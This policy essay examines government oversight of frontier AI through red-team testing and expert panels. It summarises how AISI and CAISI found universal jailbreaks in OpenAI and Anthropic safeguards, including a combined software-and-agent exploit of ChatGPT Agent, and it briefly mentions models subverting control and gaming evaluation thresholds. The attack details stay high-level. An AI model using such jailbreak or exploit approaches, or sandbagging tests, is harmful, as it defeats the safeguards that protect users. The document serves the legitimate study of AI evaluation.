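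The testers then report the flaw privately, so the developer can fix it before attackers learn of it. Between May and August 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, fixed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers. After government testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than only that jailbreak.

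In the retest, the team repeats the original attack, tries variations on it, and checks that the repair has not made the model refuse too many harmless requests. A safeguard can learn to recognise an old attack without getting better at stopping new ones. OpenAI tried to measure this with GPT-6 Astra. The company reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and generated half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacking model whose prompts it had kept out of Astra's training.

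### How long safeguards have held

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by the working time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

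The 40-fold figure compares only two systems, not the whole industry. Some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. Protection also varied within a single model, and AISI's experts needed far more time to get past the safeguards against biological misuse than those against other harmful requests. Developers often build monitors that cover only one kind of misuse. An official who hears that a model withstood hours of expert attack should therefore ask which kinds of harmful request the experts tried.

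Officials also cannot assume that the most capable model is the best protected. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific reasoning with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in scores accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance, and the developer's investment in safeguards mattered more.

In April 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. An expert took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks it had verified from other outside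 teams' attacks on the cyber safeguards, but this does not establish that AISI's jailbreak had stopped working.

A test lasting a few days may be too short, even if an expert can defeat the safeguards in six hours. Those six hours covered only the attack. The government still did not know whether the repair had worked, and to find out, AISI would have needed a correctly configured version and time to attack it again. Its experts had also been testing OpenAI's safeguards for almost a year, so their six-hour attack probably drew on what they had already learned.

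The work AISI and OpenAI did in the summer of 2025 shows how repeated rounds of testing can strengthen safeguards. Their staff met roughly once a week. AISI began with an older model and an earlier version of the safeguards, and over four rounds of attack and repair it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven. AISI had not yet tested the updated system when OpenAI published the system card, but the collaboration continued through the launch of GPT-5 in August. Towards the end of the rapid testing, developing a universal attack required sophisticated methods and set off so many automated warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

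Most of these details come from the developers. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirm that the work took place, but refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The companies' accounts of their own flaws are fairly credible, since they had little reason to invent them, but their accounts of the repairs deserve more caution because they have an interest in showing that their safeguards improved.

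### What testers gain from more time

CAISSI, then called CAISI, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Its staff used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after its release. They found two previously unknown software flaws but at first thought that attackers could not exploit them because of the product's other protections.

After further analysis, they combined the two flaws with an attack on the AI agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

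If the team had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported two harmless flaws, and a panel reading that report would have had little reason to object. The team needed specialists in both conventional computer security and AI, and time to work out how their findings fitted together. But the product was already on sale when the team attacked it, so even a fast fix came after the public had been exposed. A long test started before launch could have prevented that exposure, and one that continues after launch can still limit it.

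Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its work with the two governments. It said that one-off evaluations were useful but that outside teams found more complex flaws once they knew its systems well. The company was in contact with these teams every day during critical phases. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build tools suited to the model or rerun tests that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious weaknesses.

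Some safeguards also work only over time. A developer may ban a user after a series of suspicious requests, or search for dangerous patterns across many conversations, and a handful of test questions won't show whether either safeguard works. OpenAI checked its enforcement on ChatGPT Agent by sending two days of red-team conversations through its normal process. The process sent every red-teamer active in those two days to human review, and staff banned their accounts. When a developer turns such bans off for AISI's tests, the time AISI takes to jailbreak a system may therefore make it look easier to attack than it is.

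Automated attacks can speed up part of the work. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks. A single chip would have needed about 80 years, but thousands of chips could finish in days. Developers still need time to understand each flaw, repair it and check that the repair holds. OpenAI said it would keep the automated search running after release, and would reproduce, mitigate and retest any jailbreaks that people reported.

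### Whether results depend on the team

A skilled team may break a model that a weaker team declares secure. Results differed widely in two tests of ChatGPT Agent. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the product over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let testers past some layers of protection but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. AISI found seven universal attacks over its four rounds. It had inside information and began with an earlier version of the safeguards, so its testers weren't necessarily better. But a government that had hired only FAR.AI would have received a more reassuring report.

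The objection matters little when a test finds a successful attack. Finding the attack may have taken unusual skill, but another team can repeat it and confirm the result. The objection matters more when the result is how long an attack took, and most when the test found nothing.

Testers reduce the problem partly by standardising the tasks. If every team uses the same requests and scores the answers against the same rubric, officials can compare models and teams more fairly. The choice of requests still affects the result. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on all the malicious requests in OpenAI's set, and a government relying on a similar test should add its own requests that the developer has not seen.

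Teams can also record their effort. An official can learn very little from "no universal jailbreak found" without knowing the number of hours, the testers' experience, their access and the computing power they used. OpenAI's 2025 campaigns to test its biological safeguards exceeded 5,000 hours, but hours alone can mislead, because an hour from a newcomer is worth less than one from a specialist who knows the system. For ability tests, AISI has found that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing use changes its measured ability, so the limit belongs in the results too. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and principles for evaluating safeguards, both of which other teams can follow.

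The third remedy is to use several teams that don't share their findings until the end. Anthropic combines government testers with public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The bounties bring in many varied reports, and the expert teams find subtler problems.

The overlap between independent teams' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's flaws, so its eight flaws may be about 40 percent of all flaws, which would put the total at 20. The teams have found 14 different flaws, so about six would remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. For AI models the estimate will usually be too low, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is likely to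 be hard for the other.

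## The case for combining the two

A red team can estimate that six flaws remain undiscovered, but an official can't decide from that number alone whether to ask for a delay. Someone still has to judge how bad those flaws might be, who could exploit them, and whether another month of testing is worthwhile. Supporters of combining the two methods give that judgement to a panel, which interprets the red team's record of its attacks on the model.

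Supporters of combining the two methods also want the testers and the panel members to be different people, because a panel member who had designed the attacks would be judging their own work. A tester who spent three weeks building a jailbreak has a reason to think it is important, and one who found nothing has a reason to think the search was thorough.

Before the model arrives, the panel would write down which harms it wants examined and what evidence would change its advice. The red team would report its successes and failures, the hours it spent and the access it had, and the panel could send the team back with further questions. A panel with that power might have asked whether an attacker could combine the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that CAISI's staff at first thought harmless.

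European Union law comes closest to this arrangement because it gives separate roles to the scientific panel, any outside testers and the Commission.

### Four American designs

American proposals assign the roles differently. The Federation of American Scientists suggested in October that federally funded research centres assess models while security-cleared agencies make the final decision. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers. Sexton (2026) argued in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, for mandatory vetting before release by either CAISSI or private verifiers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of testing organisations, calls for outside evaluators to work inside the companies.

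| Design | Who tests | Who judges | Who pays | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres | The centres | Cleared agencies | The government | Nobody, because the framework is voluntary |
| Licensed private verifiers | The verifier or its subcontractors | The verifier, then the Commerce Secretary | The developer | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Mandatory vetting by CAISSI | CAISSI | CAISSI | The government | CAISSI |
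| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators inside the company | The same evaluators | Left open, but pay cannot depend on findings | Only the developer |

Only the research centres would leave the verdict entirely to someone else. The other designs guard against different failures.

### One agency as author and judge of the standard

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets and applies the classified threshold, so the official who chose the threshold is also the one best placed to notice if it measures the wrong thing.

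The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate outside assessors from its research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use, in which an outside assessor examines a product and an agency authorises it. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

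The centres are less independent of the government. They work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department, so a centre that kept finding fault with the threshold would be criticising its own customer. The design is therefore better at catching honest mistakes than at resisting pressure from the government.

### Verifiers paid by the companies they check

The FRONTIER Act would apply its verification rules to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety policies, monitoring and repairs reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more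 than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften a report before officials read it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether they were adequate.

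Supporters see an advantage in competition. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, praised the bill for holding every verifier to one public standard while letting each improve its own methods. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, liked that the bill keeps detailed technical standards out of the law. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that the bill would create a market for safety specialists outside the AI companies that now employ most of them.

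Developers in that market choose and pay their own verifiers, so a verifier with a reputation for strictness could lose customers. Sexton warned that badly designed verifiers might become rubber stamps. The bill forbids developers from tying an auditor's payment to the results of a separate annual audit, which checks whether they follow their own safety policies. It has no such ban for the licensed verifiers, and leaves their conflicts of interest to rules that the Under Secretary would write. Even a ban would not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient firm the following year.

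The main penalty for a lenient verifier is the loss of its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the firm verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the firm had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Panels of experts would advise on granting and revoking licences, so they would judge the verifiers rather than the models. But the bill protects licensed verifiers, even careless ones, from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

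A second proposal from the same think tank, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would stop developers from choosing their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Companies would still fund the work, but an auditor could not win business by being lenient. But the fees are opt-in, so a developer that expected a hard audit could presumably stay out.

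States have moved in the same direction. California's SB 813 proposed licensed private verifiers. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that the state wants mandatory audits by outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois will require outside audits of companies' compliance from 2028. The federal bill would override much of this. Its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says states could not impose new auditing or verification duties on developers. In September the bill was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

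Sexton identified a larger gap in the bill, which never requires anyone to decide before launch whether a model should be released. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. But reports are due only every six months, so a developer could release a new model between two of them. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a major change but doesn't have to. Sexton's proposal would require a release decision before launch and allow regulators to reverse it later.

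### Evaluators inside the company

Some dangers arise long before there is a finished model to test, as the Hugging Face hack did. For this reason, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for placing evaluators inside the company, where they could watch how it trains, monitors and uses its models. They would then rely less on the documents the company chooses to send a panel.

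More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and a former chief AI officer of the NSA. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent. AI companies may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings.
- Each company should admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree.
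- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive material.
- Companies may not retaliate, and evaluators need funding that would survive an unwelcome finding.
- Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British research centre GovAI, adds that the work should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns.

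OpenAI announced a first version on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and agreed that the terms fall short of the promise.

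According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which lets readers judge how much a reassuring report is worth. The timing of publication is harder to settle. In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but if the delay runs past the launch, the public learns of the problem only after the decision to release the model.

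Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced shared funders, overlapping board members and former AI company staff among the Forum's twelve member organisations. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), found gaps in the Forum's conflict-of-interest standard, whose employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also does little to address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. None of this proves that any finding was biased, but it does weaken the benefit of using several organisations, since four reports from groups with the same backers are worth less than four from unconnected groups.

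Embedded evaluators can't stop a release, and the Forum calls them a complement to other oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence a company's decisions. A government panel could give the findings more influence by reading the evaluators' reports before each launch and asking the company to respond to them.

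### CAISSI and the White House

Testing can be subject to political pressure even when developers don't fund it. A government agency needs no income from the companies it tests, but its staff answer to officials who may want a particular result.

In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the science and technology director and the national cyber director.

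CAISI was in a poor position to resist pressure. It had hired and fired a director within days in April, the replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Critics told the AP they feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because an agency can gain resources while losing independence. The arrangement's informality is also a problem, since it leaves no published order for Congress or a court to examine. And because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, outsiders can't compare its findings with what officials later announce.

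Sexton said the drawbacks of vetting by CAISSI include the slowness of government agencies and White House interference, such as the June order against Fable 5. Private verifiers would make the assessment somewhat more independent of the White House. But under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary still decides whether to suspend a model, so politics could influence that final decision.

The bill limits that influence through procedure. According to the sponsors' summary, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary needs a new written finding to renew a final order. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives a copy of every order. These rules make an arbitrary suspension difficult, but they offer no remedy when the Secretary ignores a verifier's warning.

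### What stays secret

The threshold in the NSA-led framework is classified, and there are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A realistic benchmark of hacking ability could reveal which techniques the NSA considers decisive and which systems it thinks are vulnerable. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train a model to score just below the threshold.

Critics of the secrecy mostly accept this. De Mooy (2026) noted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has for decades published export-control thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the review's maximum length and the standard of evidence. They could also choose each outcome from a fixed list, explain it in writing, release yearly statistics and announce any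 restriction promptly.

De Mooy also wanted developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. A public threshold for computing power would allow that. The FRONTIER Act uses 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because developers can increase a model's abilities with additional training that takes little computing power. De Mooy would use the threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous abilities.

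Groups across the political spectrum want openness. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups (2026) asked the president to publish the White House AI framework's standards, requirements and structure. The signatories range from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers and could let the large ones shape the rules.

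Taylor (2026), who helped set up the centre that is now CAISSI, went further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, arguing that the centre should publish a tier of evaluations alongside the classified one, starting with areas such as biodefence and child safety. To the objection that published tests show adversaries what to evade, Taylor replied that cryptographers publish the algorithms that protect government systems, and that people trust those algorithms because they are public.

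Publishing a test for AI models is only partly like publishing an encryption algorithm. A good encryption algorithm stays secure when everyone knows it because the key remains secret. But a developer can train a model on published test questions, after which a good score means little. Publishing the test method while keeping the questions secret is a closer equivalent.

A recent experiment suggests that this can work even when the developer also has secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept the model hidden from the testers. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reported that the test used specialised hardware to show that each side had followed the rules, though the testers still had to trust Google for part of the process. A government could use a similar method to run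 secret questions on a developer's computers.

For now, outside experts cannot check whether the threshold captures the abilities that matter, whether officials apply it equally to rival companies, or how often officials have missed a dangerous model. They also cannot judge the choice of organisations given early access. About 100 had it by August, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write such criteria, based on what each organisation does. The agencies involved may lack full information too, as Whitford (2026) reported an apparent lack of coordination between the civilian and intelligence sides in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*.

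### Speed, responsibility and rubber stamps

Opponents of adding a panel to a red-team test say that a 30-day review has no room for another step. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that its assessors would need time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the research centres already have contracts, staff and secure facilities. A panel can also do much of its work early. Members can declare their interests, agree on the questions and fix the pooling rule before the model arrives, then read results as the testers produce them. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results published their assessment in two weeks.

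De Mooy proposed that a model should be released by default when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a legal power and explains why. That would stop officials from delaying indefinitely, but it would also reward a developer that handed over a badly configured model and waited for the period to end. Starting the review period only when testers have a working version would remove that incentive.

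Another objection is that shared work blurs responsibility. After a disaster, the testers could say they only ran the tests, the panel could say it only gave advice, and the official could say the experts had seen no problem. Supporters would require each party to sign for its own part. The FRONTIER Act does some of this by requiring a named person at the verifier to certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing important, holding the verifier responsible for its subcontractors' work, and allowing only the Secretary to issue an emergency order. De Mooy's written reasons would fill a gap in the bill if they also covered decisions to allow a model's release.

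The most serious objection is that a panel may approve whatever the testers give it. Its members have not used the model, have little time, and know less about the results than the testers do. Choosing the questions in advance helps, because the panel can then see which ones the testers left unanswered. A second team that reports separately also helps, because members who read two conflicting accounts have to work out why they differ.

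Neither expert panels nor red-team tests help much unless the panel can get more evidence. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings. A government could give its panel a similar power and reserve testing time for it. It could then publish how often the panel used that power, since there would be reason for some suspicion if a panel had reviewed twenty models without ever asking for more tests.

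## Whether experts can judge a model without attacking it

A panel that can order more tests still has to decide when it needs them. Defenders of panels say specialists can often infer how dangerous a model is from documents, existing test results and experience with similar models. Red-teamers reply that experts who reasoned this way have often been wrong, sometimes about systems they knew well. Both sides have evidence, but much of it is about different kinds of judgement.

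Suppose a panel has to advise on a model's hacking ability. Before anyone tests the model, the panel can only forecast how well it will do. Once testers produce scores, the panel has to interpret them, for example by working out whether a jump in scores comes from a better model or a bigger testing budget. It also has to judge whether the ability would matter against real companies that defend themselves. Experts may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

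In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that confidently judging whether a model increases biological risk requires both a sound account of how the harm would occur and a robust way to test that account. Specialists can write the account without running a test, so their judgment alone can meet only the first requirement.

### Forecasting an ability before anyone measures it

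The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how language models might change the risk of a man-made epidemic (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). Most of the experts had doctorates.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised the estimate for thirteen scenarios in which models had gained a new ability. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent initially, and at 1.5 percent if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at working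 out why a laboratory procedure has failed.

The median participant expected no model to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio later found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on the test's questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, while o3 scored 43.8 percent.

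An official who had asked the experts for a single figure would have received 0.3 percent. Within months, a model matched the virologists, and by the experts' own reasoning the risk was then 1.5 percent, five times higher. It took a measurement to show the error, but that measurement was a benchmark with a human comparison group, not an attack, so the study supports testing models in general more than it supports red-teaming.

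*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* criticizes the sample because only 46 of the roughly 1,500 experts the institute invited finished the survey, perhaps because the invitation warned that it would take 5 to 15 hours. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend that time, which would push the risk estimates up. This bias does little to explain the late date, since worried experts would, if anything, expect faster progress.

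Experts made the same mistake in later surveys. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a standing panel about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, but the forecast was still off by about five years.

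Expertise helps with forecasting. *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* scored forecasts from an earlier tournament on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Specialists did about as well as superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), and both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. A panel would therefore probably forecast better than officials guessing for themselves, but it would tend to underestimate the next model.

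### Accuracy and calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain partly because they forecast it every day and soon learn whether they were right. Specialists judging frontier models rarely get such quick feedback.

The most encouraging record in AI comes from an open survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how 421 people, most of them early in their careers, did on questions about the year ahead. A newsletter and social media had brought most of them in. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close:

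| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The organisers added o3's scores several weeks after the survey opened. This raised the starting point for FrontierMath to 24 percent, which makes that forecast less impressive. Respondents erred most on hacking, the ability that governments examine most closely. Some of them had assumed that developers would avoid reporting high hacking scores.

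Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risk. The median estimate was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the three events were independent and the estimates well calibrated, this would happen about 12 percent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of underestimation. The outcomes were also decisions by a company rather than measurements of risk.

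The survey shows that a crowd's middle estimate can be accurate when there is a clear trend to extend. It would have needed many more questions to establish that the respondents were well calibrated. Unlike members of a structured panel, they did not discuss a shared evidence file or revise their estimates.

### Confident officials and small test teams

Red-teamers can point to a starker failure in weapons development. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review of weapons under development by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that nearly all the major programmes tested between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could have crippled a mission. In one case, a team of two got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing.

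Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Officials at one agency listed the security controls they had put in place but could cite no test results. Others dismissed bad results as unrealistic because the testers had more information than an enemy would. Officials at the National Security Agency and the test organisations replied that real enemies would not face the testers' limits on time and money.

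A panel that reads a developer's list of filters and monitors is in much the same position as an official with a list of security controls. A panel that reads only a repair plan can also be badly misinformed. One weapons programme, for example, had fixed only one of the 20 flaws that an earlier test had found, and its officials blamed the contractor.

The comparison is limited, partly because the officials were judging their own programmes and had reason to hope the systems were sound. Most members of a good panel would have no such stake. GAO interviewed nine programme offices, chosen for variety, and warned against generalising from them. None of the officials gave a probability that could be scored for accuracy. The review also concerned whether protections hold, so it provides little evidence of how well experts can estimate what a model can do.

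GAO's auditors read the test reports and interviewed the people involved, without attacking any weapons themselves, and reached a conclusion that the officials had missed. The review is strong evidence against trusting a system because of its paperwork, but it also shows that outsiders can reach a sound judgement from tests that other people ran.

### Interpreting other people's tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in hacking ability, and sceptics said the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) similarly examined the public evidence without testing the model. It distinguished finding flaws in software from writing code that exploits them, two skills that people had conflated in the debate.

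For exploitation, the researchers combined scores from about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead. The researchers explained the disagreement by noting that some earlier comparisons had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners in April, and that others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

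The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but the organisations may simply have searched harder because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw in the code of curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, and that its main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

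This is the strongest example for defenders of panels. The researchers turned an argument about hype into two narrower findings and stated how sure they were of each. But they depended on people who had tested the model. Their index included results from Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model had improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks. If nobody had tested the April version, a careful reader of the published scores could reasonably have sided with the sceptics.

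### Judging whether an ability would matter

AISI's tests did not establish how dangerous Mythos Preview would be in practice. Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Epoch AI predicted that wide access to abilities like the model's would force defenders to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. This forecast may well be right, but the benchmark scores alone can't confirm it.

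In biology, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert estimates to convert test results into a level of risk. It estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 percent. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. These figures imply that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people, an assumption that no test of a model can check. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar middle estimates, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

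The best check so far comes from a 2025 laboratory trial that measured whether language models helped novices with biological tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before anyone knew it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
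| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models produced no measurable benefit. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the worst predictions, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

Participants in the 2025 biorisk study underestimated how well models would do on a written test, while forecasters in this study expected too much of models in a laboratory. The direction of the error depends on the question, so a government can't correct a panel's estimates by always adding a safety margin.

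Specialists still had to interpret the trial's result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The novices' lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. The 2026 models that the paper examined gave more accurate advice, so the trial did not offer lasting reassurance.

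The forecasters changed their estimates only a little. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major man-made outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their estimates also moved closer together, but nobody can yet tell whether they became more accurate.

### Scoring panels against red teams

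Governments could settle much of the dispute by doing with frontier models what Parry and colleagues did with the trial. Before a red-team test, panel members would read the documents and privately record their predictions. They might estimate the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, or the chance that an expert will find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours. Someone outside both groups would keep the predictions sealed until the testers had finished, so the testers couldn't try to prove the panel right or wrong.

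The Brier score is a simple way to measure forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If testers found a jailbreak, a panel that had given it a 20 percent chance would score 0.64, and one that had given it 80 percent would score 0.04. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25, so a panel with a higher average has added nothing. A harder test would compare the panel with a simple rule, such as assuming that the new model will continue the recent trend.

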